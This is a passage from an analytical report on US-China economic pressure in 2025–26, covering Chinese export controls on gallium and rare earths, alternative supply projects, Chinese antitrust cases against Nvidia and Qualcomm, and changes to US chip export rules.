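Most of the metal came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. Hart and Funaiole think recycled factory scrap probably explains most of these imports. They add that companies moving metal between their own plants in Canada and the United States can inflate the figures. But some of the imports were probably new metal from China. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were sending gallium through third countries under false descriptions.

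A ban on gallium is hard to enforce because the quantities are so small. American manufacturers use just over three cubic metres of it a year. Gallium is also a chemical element, so once a foreign refiner has melted it with other metal, nothing about it shows where it came from.

Japan's yttrium imports suggest that there is a limit to how much material can be rerouted through other countries. Japan imported 294 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, of which only 18 came directly from China. Some came from South Korea, and China's exports to South Korea rose in the same period, so some of this material may have been Chinese. Even so, Japan's total imports fell by about 70%, and its average import price in September was 64 times that of a year before. If traders could easily move large amounts through other countries, the price would have risen less. China can make a material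 scarce and very expensive for a chosen country, but it can't keep out the last few tonnes, and a few tonnes of a metal like gallium can support a lot of production.

Chinese suppliers fear punishment, so they withhold more material than the licensing rules alone would require. Reuters' *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026) describes four cases in which Chinese companies declined to send material because a customer might resell it to a banned user. Others stopped supplying American companies in August 2026, after China imposed sanctions on the Responsible Business Alliance, an American group that monitors supply chains. These suppliers worried that the government would punish them for cooperating with audits linked to the group.

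### How the general licences have worked

The promised general licences would ease China's export controls but not remove them, although after the Busan summit the White House called them the "de facto removal" of the controls imposed since 2023. A general licence lets an exporter make repeated shipments to named buyers for up to three years without applying for each one, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*. Officials still vet the buyers, and the parties should already have a good record under ordinary licences.

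In December 2025, at least three Chinese magnet makers obtained the first year-long export permits for particular customers. Only large exporters could apply. MOFCOM said it approved civilian applications promptly. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that China was designing a "validated end-user" scheme, modelled on an American one, which would exclude companies with ties to US defence contractors (Asia Financial's *China Says It’ll Approve Rare Earth Licences For ‘Civilian Use’*).

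No reliable public figure exists for the share of applications MOFCOM approves, so its licensing has to be judged from shipments and company reports. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it generally received permits for Asia and Europe but had not received one for the United States. Hart and Funaiole consider several explanations for the delays: an overloaded ministry, real concern about military use, help for Chinese makers of gallium devices, and a wish to keep bargaining power. They note that the backlog explanation becomes less convincing the longer the delay lasts. AXT's experience also weakens that explanation, since the officials who approve its exports to Europe could process American ones too.

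By September 2026 some American companies had waited more than six months for mineral licences, according to Reuters. Approvals tended to improve around summits. China sent the United States no yttrium in May or June 2026, but sent 27 tonnes in July. Several companies received multiple licences shortly before President Xi's September visit to Washington. Chinese officials hoped to bargain with the offer of more licences during that visit, according to The Business Times.

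American officials grew less satisfied over the year. In May 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer gave China a "passing grade", and in July he called its compliance "not perfect". In November Treasury Secretary Bessent demanded that China carry out its Busan promises, and Greer asked for "concrete actions" on rare earths. A former senior official told The National that some in the administration think China has "overpromised and underdelivered". That complaint covers more than minerals, since Washington also tracks China's purchases of farm goods, aircraft and engines.

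Chinese officials say the United States broke the truce first, when the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, restricted Chinese testing laboratories, drones, routers and other equipment. Wang reports that when the Americans raised rare earths in the November call, the Chinese side turned to recent US restrictions instead of answering.

American officials estimate that China has delivered about two-thirds of what it promised the United States, according to UDN. Customs data show that China's direct shipments to the United States have been about four-fifths of their former level for magnets, half for yttrium and almost zero for gallium. The promise has worked best for magnets, whose absence stopped car plants in 2025, and worst for materials with obvious military uses.

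### Replacement projects

The United States is refining more rare earths, but most of them are light rare earths, and it is much further behind on the restricted elements. It produced 8,900 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, up from 4,300 in 2024, according to the USGS (2026). Exports of ores and compounds fell from 37,500 to 14,000 tonnes as more material stayed in the country. The consultancy CRU, cited by Wang, estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

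In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first producer of separated heavy rare earths outside China, at its plant in Malaysia. The Japanese trading house Sojitz has imported dysprosium and terbium from Lynas since October 2025. Sojitz expects more medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, while Lynas plans to start producing yttrium by 2028. SMM's weekly reviews, including *South American Legislation Reshapes Supply, Europe Accelerates Magnet Delivery and Military-Civil Separation*, describe several other projects.

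| Project and owner | Planned output | For comparison | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian plant, Lynas | Dysprosium and terbium now, yttrium later | Japan bought 887 t of Chinese yttrium in nine months of 2025 | Producing; yttrium by 2028 |
| Lofdal mine, Namibia, under study by Toyota Tsusho | 117 t of dysprosium and 17.5 t of terbium a year | Japan was buying about 30 t of Chinese terbium a year in 2025 | Decision by March 2027 |
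| Caremag plant, France, backed by Iwatani | Heavy rare earths from 2,000 t of old magnets and 5,000 t of ore a year | About half of the heavy rare earths will go to Japan | Commercial scale in 2027–28 |
| Serra Verde mine, Brazil, USA Rare Earth | About 6,400 t of mixed rare earth oxides a year | The US used about 27,000 t of compounds and metals in 2025 | Commercial shipments since November 2026 |
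| Magnet plant in South Carolina, USA Rare Earth | Metal and magnets | The US imports about 6,000 t of Chinese magnets a year | Under construction |
| Magnet plant in Estonia, Neo Performance Materials | 2,000 t a year, later 5,000 t | China exports about 6,000 t a month | First commercial shipments |
| Gallium and scandium plant in Louisiana, a US company with a $29.9 million Pentagon award | Demonstration scale | The US uses 19 t of gallium a year | In development |

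The tonnages in the two columns are not always equivalent. Serra Verde produces a mixture of elements that another plant has to separate, so its 6,400 tonnes cannot replace the same weight of finished oxides. The American consumption figure for 2025 is also three times that of 2024, probably because companies were stockpiling.

SMM expects Lofdal to reach commercial scale in 2027–28, along with Caremag and the Lynas expansion. That looks optimistic for Lofdal, whose developer has not yet decided to build the mine. The French chemicals company Solvay already has the skills to separate rare earths but lacks ore. In November 2026 it agreed to buy mixed rare earths containing yttrium from Viridis, which expects to begin shipping from its Brazilian project in 2028.

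In November 2026, USA Rare Earth announced that it had delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado. Kern describes the delivery as samples for one unnamed customer to test. Chipmakers and engine makers test a new supplier's material before they rely on it, so delivering samples is a necessary step toward supplying them but does not yet add to the supply they can use.

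Magnets are closer to large-scale replacement. Neo's Estonian plant has begun shipping magnets for electric car motors, the most demanding civilian use, and at full output its first phase could cover about a third of what the United States imports directly from China. But a year of that output equals only about ten days of China's worldwide magnet exports, and the plant still has to buy its rare earths from other suppliers. Recycling may provide some of them. Cyclic Materials' plant in Arizona can process 25,000 tonnes of magnet scrap a year and was about to ship its first products in autumn 2026.

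One medium-sized plant would produce enough gallium to supply the United States. Schnebele lists newly announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but Hart and Funaiole doubt that the American-backed ones will be fully operational before mid-2027. Neo, the main North American supplier, recycles gallium and says a lack of scrap is limiting its growth.

Germanium has attracted less new construction. Canada already refines concentrate from a mine in Alaska, and the US Department of Energy has offered money to recover germanium from existing industrial processes. Restarting the closed Tennessee mine would help only if a refinery recovered the germanium. When the mine last operated, the nearby smelter exported the germanium as an intermediate product.

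### Price floors, stockpiles and Pax Silica

A new refinery outside China has to stay in business when Chinese exports return and prices fall. Sprott's analysts argue, in the report finanzen.at summarises, that lenders need a guaranteed minimum price to judge what the refinery will earn once it opens, and that a very high price today is little use for this. Sprott sells a fund of rare earth companies, so it has a commercial interest here, but the reasoning is sound.

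The main American example is a ten-year agreement between the Pentagon and MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California. It sets a price floor of $110 a kilogram for the neodymium and praseodymium in products that MP sells or stockpiles. When the market price is lower, the government pays MP the difference. At a market price of $70, that would be $40 a kilogram, or $40 million on 1,000 tonnes.

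MP recorded $8.1 million of income from this guarantee in the quarter to 30 September 2026, when prices outside China fell below the floor. At a shortfall of $40 a kilogram, that sum would cover only about 200 tonnes. The guarantee could cost much more if China cut its prices, a risk it moves from MP to the taxpayer.

MP's price floor keeps an American mine and refinery in business and gives magnet makers a domestic supplier, but it does little directly for yttrium or gallium supply. Lynas has a broader arrangement. In March 2026 it agreed a price floor with JARE, a venture involving Sojitz and a Japanese state agency, and by late October minimum prices covered more than half of its output. Lynas says that offering dysprosium and terbium alongside lighter rare earths helps it win longer contracts.

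Project Vault, a $12 billion American effort to stockpile strategic minerals, has plenty of money for the materials in this dispute. Even at the record price of April 2026, a year of American gallium consumption would cost about $35 million, or 0.3% of the fund. But metal to buy is hard to find, as it is for any stockpile started during a shortage. Governments would do better to buy when China loosens its export licensing, although Beijing can spot large orders and may refuse them.

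Washington has also founded Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to move the semiconductor supply chain away from China. India joined in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026). No single member has enough ore, refining capacity and demand on its own, but the group could divide these roles among its members. The agreement does not itself add any capacity to separate yttrium.

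### Official promises and independent forecasts

In November 2026, North American buyers were paying about 185 times the Chinese price for yttrium. President Trump had predicted in October 2025, as he signed a minerals agreement with Australia, that in about a year the United States would have more critical minerals than it knew what to do with.

Independent forecasts give longer timelines, which vary by material. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that alternative supply chains would take years, while Tom's Hardware wrote of several years, "if not decades". Decades seems too pessimistic for magnets, because Neo already ships them to carmakers. Replacing the gallium supply in 2027 or 2028 is plausible because the amounts are so small. The supply of heavy rare earths is the hardest to replace. Under the company plans above, new plants would produce their first substantial yttrium in 2028. Such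 projects often run late, and China's ban on exporting separation technology makes delays more likely.

The truce may slow efforts to replace Chinese supply. Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics argues that calm periods make replacement less urgent because they restore access to cheaper Chinese material. Shares in rare earth companies outside China have been falling even as yttrium prices have soared, and lower share prices make it harder for developers to raise money. Almost none of the new heavy rare earth or gallium capacity will be running when China's suspensions expire in January 2027.

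## What do the antitrust cases against US chip firms add?

China can also use antitrust law to put pressure on an American chip company without restricting its supplies. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's antitrust authority, reviews mergers between foreign companies that sell in China. It can refuse approval, delay it, or attach conditions that bind the merged company for years. SAMR is now investigating Nvidia over conditions it set in 2020, and in October 2025 it opened a case against Qualcomm, an American designer of phone and car chips. The Nvidia case is the more serious of the two because the company may be unable to obey both governments.

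### How China can bind a merger between foreign companies

The legal basis is the National People's Congress's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), which applies to conduct abroad if it restricts competition in the Chinese market. Companies whose deal exceeds a size threshold must notify SAMR and wait for approval. SAMR can also demand notification of a smaller deal if there is evidence that the deal may harm competition.

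Other governments claim similar powers. When Nvidia agreed in March 2019 to buy Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of networking equipment for data centres, it needed approval from the United States, the European Union, Mexico and Israel as well as China. SAMR could not have stopped the companies from closing the deal abroad, but it could have fined them or restricted their business in China. Each company made about a quarter of its sales there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Won Over Mellanox; Now It Must Clear Chinese Regulators* (2019).

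By law, a review can last at most 180 days, and the companies may go ahead if SAMR misses its deadline. But the 180 days start only when SAMR accepts the documents as complete, and companies that run out of time usually withdraw and file again. Nvidia did this in February 2020. Its review took 362 days from the first filing, according to the American law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020). The current law also lets SAMR pause the count, for example when new facts emerge.

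A regulator can end a deal without refusing it by delaying approval long enough. Qualcomm gave up its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after waiting more than 21 months for Chinese approval. Intel agreed in February 2022 to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract chipmaker, for $5.4 billion. It dropped the deal in August 2023, when the contract's deadline passed without Chinese approval, and paid Tower a $353 million termination fee. Although people often call the deal "blocked", China's antitrust regulator, SAMR, never published a refusal, so it gave no reasons and Intel had no decision to appeal.

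### The conditions on Mellanox

SAMR approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox on 16 April 2020 with seven conditions. Its concern about competition was plausible. Nvidia held at least 95% of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators, the processors most used for AI, and Mellanox held 80 to 85% of the market for one kind of equipment that connects them. The merged company could have forced customers to buy both products, or made its processors work badly with other companies' networking equipment.

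Two of the conditions are confidential. A summary by the Chinese law firm AnJie, published by Conventus Law (2020), lists the other five:

- Nvidia must not force Chinese customers to buy the two products together.
- It must supply both to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Both must keep working with other companies' equipment.
- Certain Mellanox communication software must remain open source.
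- Nvidia must protect confidential information it receives from rival manufacturers.

Most of these conditions are common in chip mergers. But the supply condition also gave customers the right to buy and stockpile the products for up to a year, which Akin Gump had never seen SAMR require. The firm's lawyers believed SAMR wanted to protect customers partly from a later tightening of US export controls. They wrote this in May 2020, more than two years before the first large US chip rule.

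SAMR's power over a merger normally ends when it approves the deal, but attaching conditions extends it. The conditions on Nvidia last at least six years and do not expire automatically. Those SAMR set eight days earlier, when the German chipmaker Infineon bought Cypress, expired automatically after five years. Nvidia has been able to apply to have its conditions removed since April 2026, but SAMR has little reason to agree while it is investigating a breach.

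The confidential conditions became an issue in Washington in December 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told the committee about a secret agreement "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" in return for approval of the merger. So far, the claim rests on Moolenaar's summary of an interview. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* notes that it is unclear whether this commitment is one of the two confidential conditions, which technologies it covers and whether it still applies. If Moolenaar's account is right, China used a merger review to influence where an American company makes its products, which goes well beyond protecting Chinese customers.

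### The investigation and the preliminary finding

On 9 December 2024, SAMR announced that it was investigating Nvidia for suspected breaches of China's antitrust law and the 2020 conditions, Global Times reported. A week earlier, the US had issued chip export controls that restricted high-bandwidth memory.

SAMR announced a preliminary finding on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the law, and said it would investigate further. The announcement came as American and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). The statement was one sentence long, according to AP's *Nvidia Results*, and did not identify the conditions that Nvidia had breached. As of early December 2026, SAMR has not announced a final decision.

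Nvidia, the company under investigation, has given the fullest account of SAMR's reasoning. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors that SAMR objected to its compliance with US export controls, which forced it to offer "degraded products" in China, and considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. Nvidia has an interest in describing the case as a conflict between two governments rather than as its own misconduct. Still, Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025, before the finding, that Chinese officials were asking whether obeying the US controls amounted to discrimination.

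### Obeying one government and breaching the other's conditions

If a Chinese cloud company had ordered Nvidia's H100 processors in early 2023, Nvidia could not have shipped them without a US licence. It could have offered the H800, a version made for China with slower connections between chips, but SAMR, China's market regulator, could have treated this as supplying on discriminatory terms. If Nvidia had offered nothing, it might have breached its duty to keep supplying China.

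The US began licensing small numbers of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip for China in February 2026, but Nvidia says the Chinese government restricted the sales. One part of that government is accusing Nvidia of selling inferior chips to Chinese customers while another discourages those customers from buying better ones, which is hard to reconcile with a case meant to secure equal supply.

SAMR could end the conflict by treating US law as a valid excuse. The antitrust law bans discrimination by dominant companies only when they differ in their treatment "without justifiable reasons". Nvidia is therefore in breach because of SAMR's interpretation, not because the two sets of rules unavoidably conflict.

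SAMR's apparent reasoning could also apply to future US rules. If the United States required location checks only in chips bound for China, Nvidia would again offer Chinese customers a different product. SAMR has not made this argument, but its one-sentence finding does not rule it out.

### How large could the fine be?

Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, gives the usual estimate that Nvidia's fine would be 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue. It puts Nvidia's sales in China at $17 billion, which implies a fine of $170 million to $1.7 billion.

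The statute only partly supports that range. The 1% minimum applies to cartels and abuse of a dominant position. The article on unlawful mergers sets no minimum, and its maximum is 10%, or RMB 5 million (about $0.7 million) if the merger did not harm competition. No article deals specifically with breaches of merger conditions, so the merger article seems the closest fit. SAMR could still try to treat unequal supply as abuse of dominance.

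The law also does not specify whether "turnover in the previous year" means Chinese or worldwide sales. In 2015, Chinese officials fined Qualcomm 8% of its 2013 sales in China, about $975 million, for abusing its patents. The table uses Nvidia's sales for its financial year to January 2025, when its worldwide revenue was about $130 billion.

| Legal basis | Sales used | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
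| Unlawful merger that did not harm competition | None | Up to about $0.7 million |
| Unlawful merger that may harm competition | China, $17 billion | Up to $1.7 billion |
| Abuse of a dominant position | China, $17 billion | $170 million to $1.7 billion |
| Unlawful merger that may harm competition | Worldwide, $130 billion | Up to $13 billion |
| Either of the 10% maximums, multiplied by five for an extremely serious case | China, $17 billion | Up to $8.5 billion |

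A 2022 amendment introduced the 10% maximum fine for merger violations (Han Kun Law Offices, 2022), two years after SAMR approved the Mellanox deal. Nvidia might argue that the older law applies, which capped fines at RMB 500,000. That argument would be weak if the breach is selling chips with reduced performance, because Nvidia began doing so after the amendment took effect in August 2022.

It is also uncertain which year's sales would count. If SAMR decides in 2027, the previous year will be 2026, when Nvidia has sold few data-centre chips in China but far more elsewhere. Its worldwide revenue in the six months to July 2026 was $178 billion. The choice between Chinese and worldwide sales would then matter much more than it did in 2025.

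Nvidia could face something worse than a fine. In its report, the company also warns of restrictions on its business in China and orders affecting its networking products. The merger article allows SAMR to order a company to sell what it bought. SAMR could hardly force Nvidia to sell an Israeli-American business six years after buying it, but it could require some lesser change as a condition of sales in China.

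### Qualcomm and Autotalks

The legal case against Qualcomm looks stronger. In May 2023 the company announced that it would buy Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate with one another. The deal was too small to require notification. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news service, reports that on 12 March 2024 SAMR told Qualcomm to notify the deal and not to complete it before approval. Two days later Qualcomm replied in writing that it was abandoning the purchase, but in June 2025 it completed the deal without approval.

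SAMR opened its investigation of Qualcomm on 10 October 2025, the day after China announced its largest rare earth package and 20 days before the presidents met in Busan. Within days, SAMR said publicly that it had acted on a tip-off and that Qualcomm had acknowledged the facts, according to *China says Qualcomm admits to facts in unreported Autotalks deal* (2025) by MLex, a regulatory news service.

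Qualcomm's admission leaves SAMR with wide discretion over the penalty. The company's revenue from China was $17.8 billion in 2024, 46% of its total, and Caixin Global puts the possible fine at up to $1.8 billion. But if SAMR found that buying Autotalks had not harmed competition, the maximum would again be about $0.7 million. The maximum fine therefore varies by a factor of roughly 2,500, depending on how SAMR judges the market for a specialised car chip.

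### The anti-dumping case and the White House promise

China announced an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips the weekend before the Nvidia finding. Such a case lets a government put extra duties on imports sold below their normal price. Analog chips handle signals such as sound, voltage and temperature. They mostly use older manufacturing technology, and companies such as Texas Instruments sell many of them in China.

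MOFCOM, not SAMR, handles anti-dumping cases, and they work differently from the merger cases. Duties would affect several American companies at once, and Chinese buyers would pay part of the cost. The duties would also help Chinese analog chipmakers, so Beijing had a commercial reason for the case even without a dispute over AI chips.

After the Busan summit, the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China "will terminate" its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including the antitrust and anti-dumping cases. The fact sheet listed this with the other Busan terms and described the Chinese measures as retaliation.

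This has not happened in the Nvidia case. Ten months after the summit, Nvidia was still warning investors about what Chinese regulators might conclude, and by early December 2026 SAMR had neither closed the case nor imposed a penalty. Either the White House claimed more than China had agreed to, or China has not kept its promise. The outcome of the Qualcomm and analog chip cases is less clear.

### Ordinary enforcement or a bargaining tool?

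SAMR would have had reasons to supervise Nvidia even without the US-China dispute over chips. Nvidia dominated its market, and it had accepted conditions in 2020 to complete its profitable purchase of Mellanox. According to Akin Gump, Chinese regulators had imposed conditions on 21 mergers in the five years to 2020, so the Mellanox decision followed an established practice. Other authorities, including the French competition authority, also take an interest in Nvidia.

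The timing of the Nvidia case nevertheless points strongly to bargaining. Nvidia had openly sold reduced-performance chips in China for about two years before SAMR opened its investigation. The investigation began one week after a major package of US chip controls, and the preliminary finding came during the Madrid talks. Fortune reported in September 2025 that observers largely saw the finding as a signal of displeasure with US chip limits. Any one of these dates could be a coincidence, but the two-year wait is harder to explain as ordinary enforcement.

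The Nvidia and Qualcomm cases differ more clearly in their published reasoning than in their timing. SAMR gave a dated account of what Qualcomm had done, which outsiders could check and the company did not dispute. For Nvidia, it published only its conclusion. A regulator confident in its reasoning would normally want to explain it, although SAMR may be saving the explanation for its final decision.

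The lack of an outcome is weaker evidence, because large antitrust cases often take years, in Europe as well as China. Dropping the Nvidia case straight after Busan would have confirmed that it was a bargaining tool. Keeping it open is equally compatible with real enforcement and with saving the case for a later negotiation. The law also lets SAMR suspend an investigation if the company promises to correct the problem, but Nvidia cannot promise to sell China its best chips unless Washington allows it.

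The Nvidia case looks mainly like a bargaining tool, though it rests on a real legal obligation. Qualcomm probably did break Chinese law, but Beijing may still have chosen when to act on it. SAMR published no reasons in the Intel case, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether Intel's purchase of Tower failed because of American chip controls, ordinary competition concerns or slow officials.

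### How this pressure differs from mineral controls

Mineral licences affect buyers in every country and push them towards other suppliers. With an antitrust case, China can target a single American company and gives up little more than officials' time. SAMR can revive the case, leave it idle or close it without changing any general rule. The Nvidia case has no expiry date, so it will continue after the mineral suspensions expire in January 2027 unless SAMR ends it.

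The less a company sells in China, the less pressure a Chinese antitrust case can put on it. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and the company describes itself as effectively shut out of that market. Its net profit that quarter was $59.7 billion, so a fine of $1.7 billion would equal less than three days' profit. By discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, Beijing has weakened its threat to exclude the company. Qualcomm has much more to lose, because almost half its revenue comes from China.

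Merger review also gives China influence over other American chip companies. Those with large Chinese sales may need SAMR's approval for their next acquisition, even if the target is in Israel or Europe. A buyer that expects a long delay may have to offer a higher termination fee, accept conditions like Nvidia's, or abandon the deal before announcing it.

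## Has Chinese pressure changed US chip controls?

Since mid-2025 the United States has lifted, relaxed or suspended four chip controls. Each change came while China was restricting mineral exports or soon after it had agreed to ease those restrictions. Chinese pressure explains two of the changes well, one partly and one hardly at all. In November 2026, days before a summit, the United States instead tightened controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures.

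As with the Chinese measures, timing alone is weak evidence that one side's actions caused the other's, because so much happened in 2025. The evidence that Chinese pressure changed US controls is stronger if officials said they had traded one measure for another, or if both sides' measures stopped and started together. It is weaker if someone else, usually Nvidia, also wanted the change and had access to the president.

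### The talks of 2025 and the Busan terms

By mid-April 2025 the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American ones. China had also begun to require export licences for seven rare earths. In Geneva on 10 and 11 May the two sides agreed to cut the tariffs to 30% and 10% for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. American officials expected rare earths to flow again, but China kept the licence requirement and approved few applications. By the end of May President Trump had accused China of breaking the agreement. China, in turn, complained about US guidance of 13 May, which warned companies anywhere against using AI chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer.

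In London on 9 and 10 June, negotiators agreed that China would issue licences faster and that the United States would remove restrictions it had added in the previous weeks. They met again in Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur before the presidents met in Busan on 30 October.

The Busan terms covered much more than technology. The United States halved a 20% fentanyl-related tariff, kept another 24% tariff on hold for a year, and suspended the Affiliates Rule and port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended its October mineral controls and promised to buy soybeans and act against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The major US chip rules of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents' meetings in 2026 extended the truce and produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion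 of goods.

The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times on the minerals extension says Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* calls the Chinese retaliation "effective". Both describe the trade war as a whole, in which the main American concession was lower tariffs, so neither establishes whether Chinese pressure changed the chip controls.

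### Chip-design software

In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the three main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's circuits and test them before manufacture. On 2 July BIS told all three companies that the requirement no longer applied.

Chinese pressure was strong that May, when the magnet shortage was halting car production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said after the London talks that Washington had imposed some measures because rare earths were not arriving, and would lift them as China approved licences.

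The software companies also wanted the limits lifted, since China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. Synopsys was waiting for Chinese antitrust approval of its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, another software company, and received it 12 days after the limits ended. But lobbying by these companies does not explain why Washington lifted its new limits on ethane and jet engine parts at about the same time.

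The case is weak evidence about whether Chinese pressure can change older chip rules. Washington seems to have restricted the software largely in response to China's delays over rare earths, and lifting the restriction only restored the rules that were in place in early May.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 chip rule. It has about 15% of the processing performance of the H100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. *Mano dura con China, guante blanco con Xi*, a column in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, dates the resumption to August, when the government issued the licences and the White House let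 sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue.

Officials changed their account of the H20 during the summer. In June they said the chip was not up for negotiation in the talks with China. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London, and Lutnick said it was part of the deal over magnets. Lutnick gave a second reason for allowing sales, that Chinese developers who keep using American chips will stay dependent on them.

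That second reason was Nvidia's own argument. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had campaigned against the ban for months and met Trump a few days before the announcement. The 15% payment suggests that the White House saw the licences at least partly as a favour to Nvidia that the company should pay for. Magnet exports had also begun to recover in June, weeks before Nvidia's announcement, so Washington did not need to release the H20 to restart them, though it may have wanted to keep them flowing.

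The July statements are still evidence that the chip decision was linked to magnets, because two cabinet members volunteered the connection. But they were defending a decision that was unpopular with many in Congress, and trading chips for magnets sounds better than giving in to a company.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department formalised the decision in January. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. It matches the H100 on that measure and has more memory. By May 2026 US approvals covered 879,000 H200s, but few had reached China.

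China was applying less pressure at this point than in the two summer cases. A month earlier, it had suspended its October controls and its minerals ban on the United States, though it could have restored them. Trump justified the decision by citing American jobs and the payment to the government, and did not present it as a concession made in exchange for minerals.

Money is a more convincing explanation. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, 879,000 H200s would bring in about $22 billion, and the US government would receive about $5.5 billion of that. Nvidia also badly wanted the sales, and its argument that they would keep China dependent on US chips had already persuaded the White House once. GZERO Media rejects that argument because China already depends on US chips and is still spending heavily to replace them.

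The best reason to doubt that Beijing forced this concession is that the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200 once Washington had allowed them, which would be odd if it had pressed for access to the chip. Chinese negotiators may have wanted something else, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's processors. In that case, they didn't get it, and the United States made the H200 decision mostly for its own reasons.

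### The Affiliates Rule

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the American 50% rule, on 29 September 2025. The rule applied worldwide, but China would have felt most of the effect because so many Chinese companies are on US restricted lists. China's October package followed ten days later, and on 10 November BIS suspended the rule for a year. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes China's suspension of the October package as given in exchange.

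The two suspensions have stayed on nearly the same schedule ever since. The American one was due to end on 9 November 2026 and the Chinese one a day later. In September 2026 the governments agreed to extend the truce, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports, and in November both extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027.

BIS has never explained why it extended the suspension. Its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives only the dates and legal authority, and leaves the public comments on the original rule for a later rulemaking. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the truce. The firm also warns that BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice. As of December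 2026, the suspension will end in about five weeks unless the governments act.

Exporters disliked the rule because they would have had to trace the owners of every customer. Washington also wanted lower tensions and soybean sales, and Trump wanted a successful summit. These reasons help explain why the United States sought a truce, but much less why it gave up this particular rule. Because a summit was already likely, BIS may have issued the rule partly to have something to trade, as with the design software. But Washington also had reason to keep it. While the rule is suspended, a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and BIS has to find and list such subsidiaries one at a time.

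### A new control days before a summit

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them abroad. The October 2023 chip rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to a sudden rise in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

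On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met President Xi in Shenzhen. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is, and regardless of the direct customer's nationality if that customer is training a model for a Chinese company.

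"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

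989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Because the score multiplies speed by bit length, a designer can't gain much by switching number formats. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is almost the same for both. VOA puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a score of roughly 36,000 each, consistent with the Blackwell generation.

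The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese-owned customers, not its total size. The computing power of "linked data centres", which share work over a network as one system, is added together. Suppose an operator has 500 H100s serving Chinese customers in Japan and another 500 in Australia. Each site provides 7,912,000 units, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15,824,000 and the chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers.

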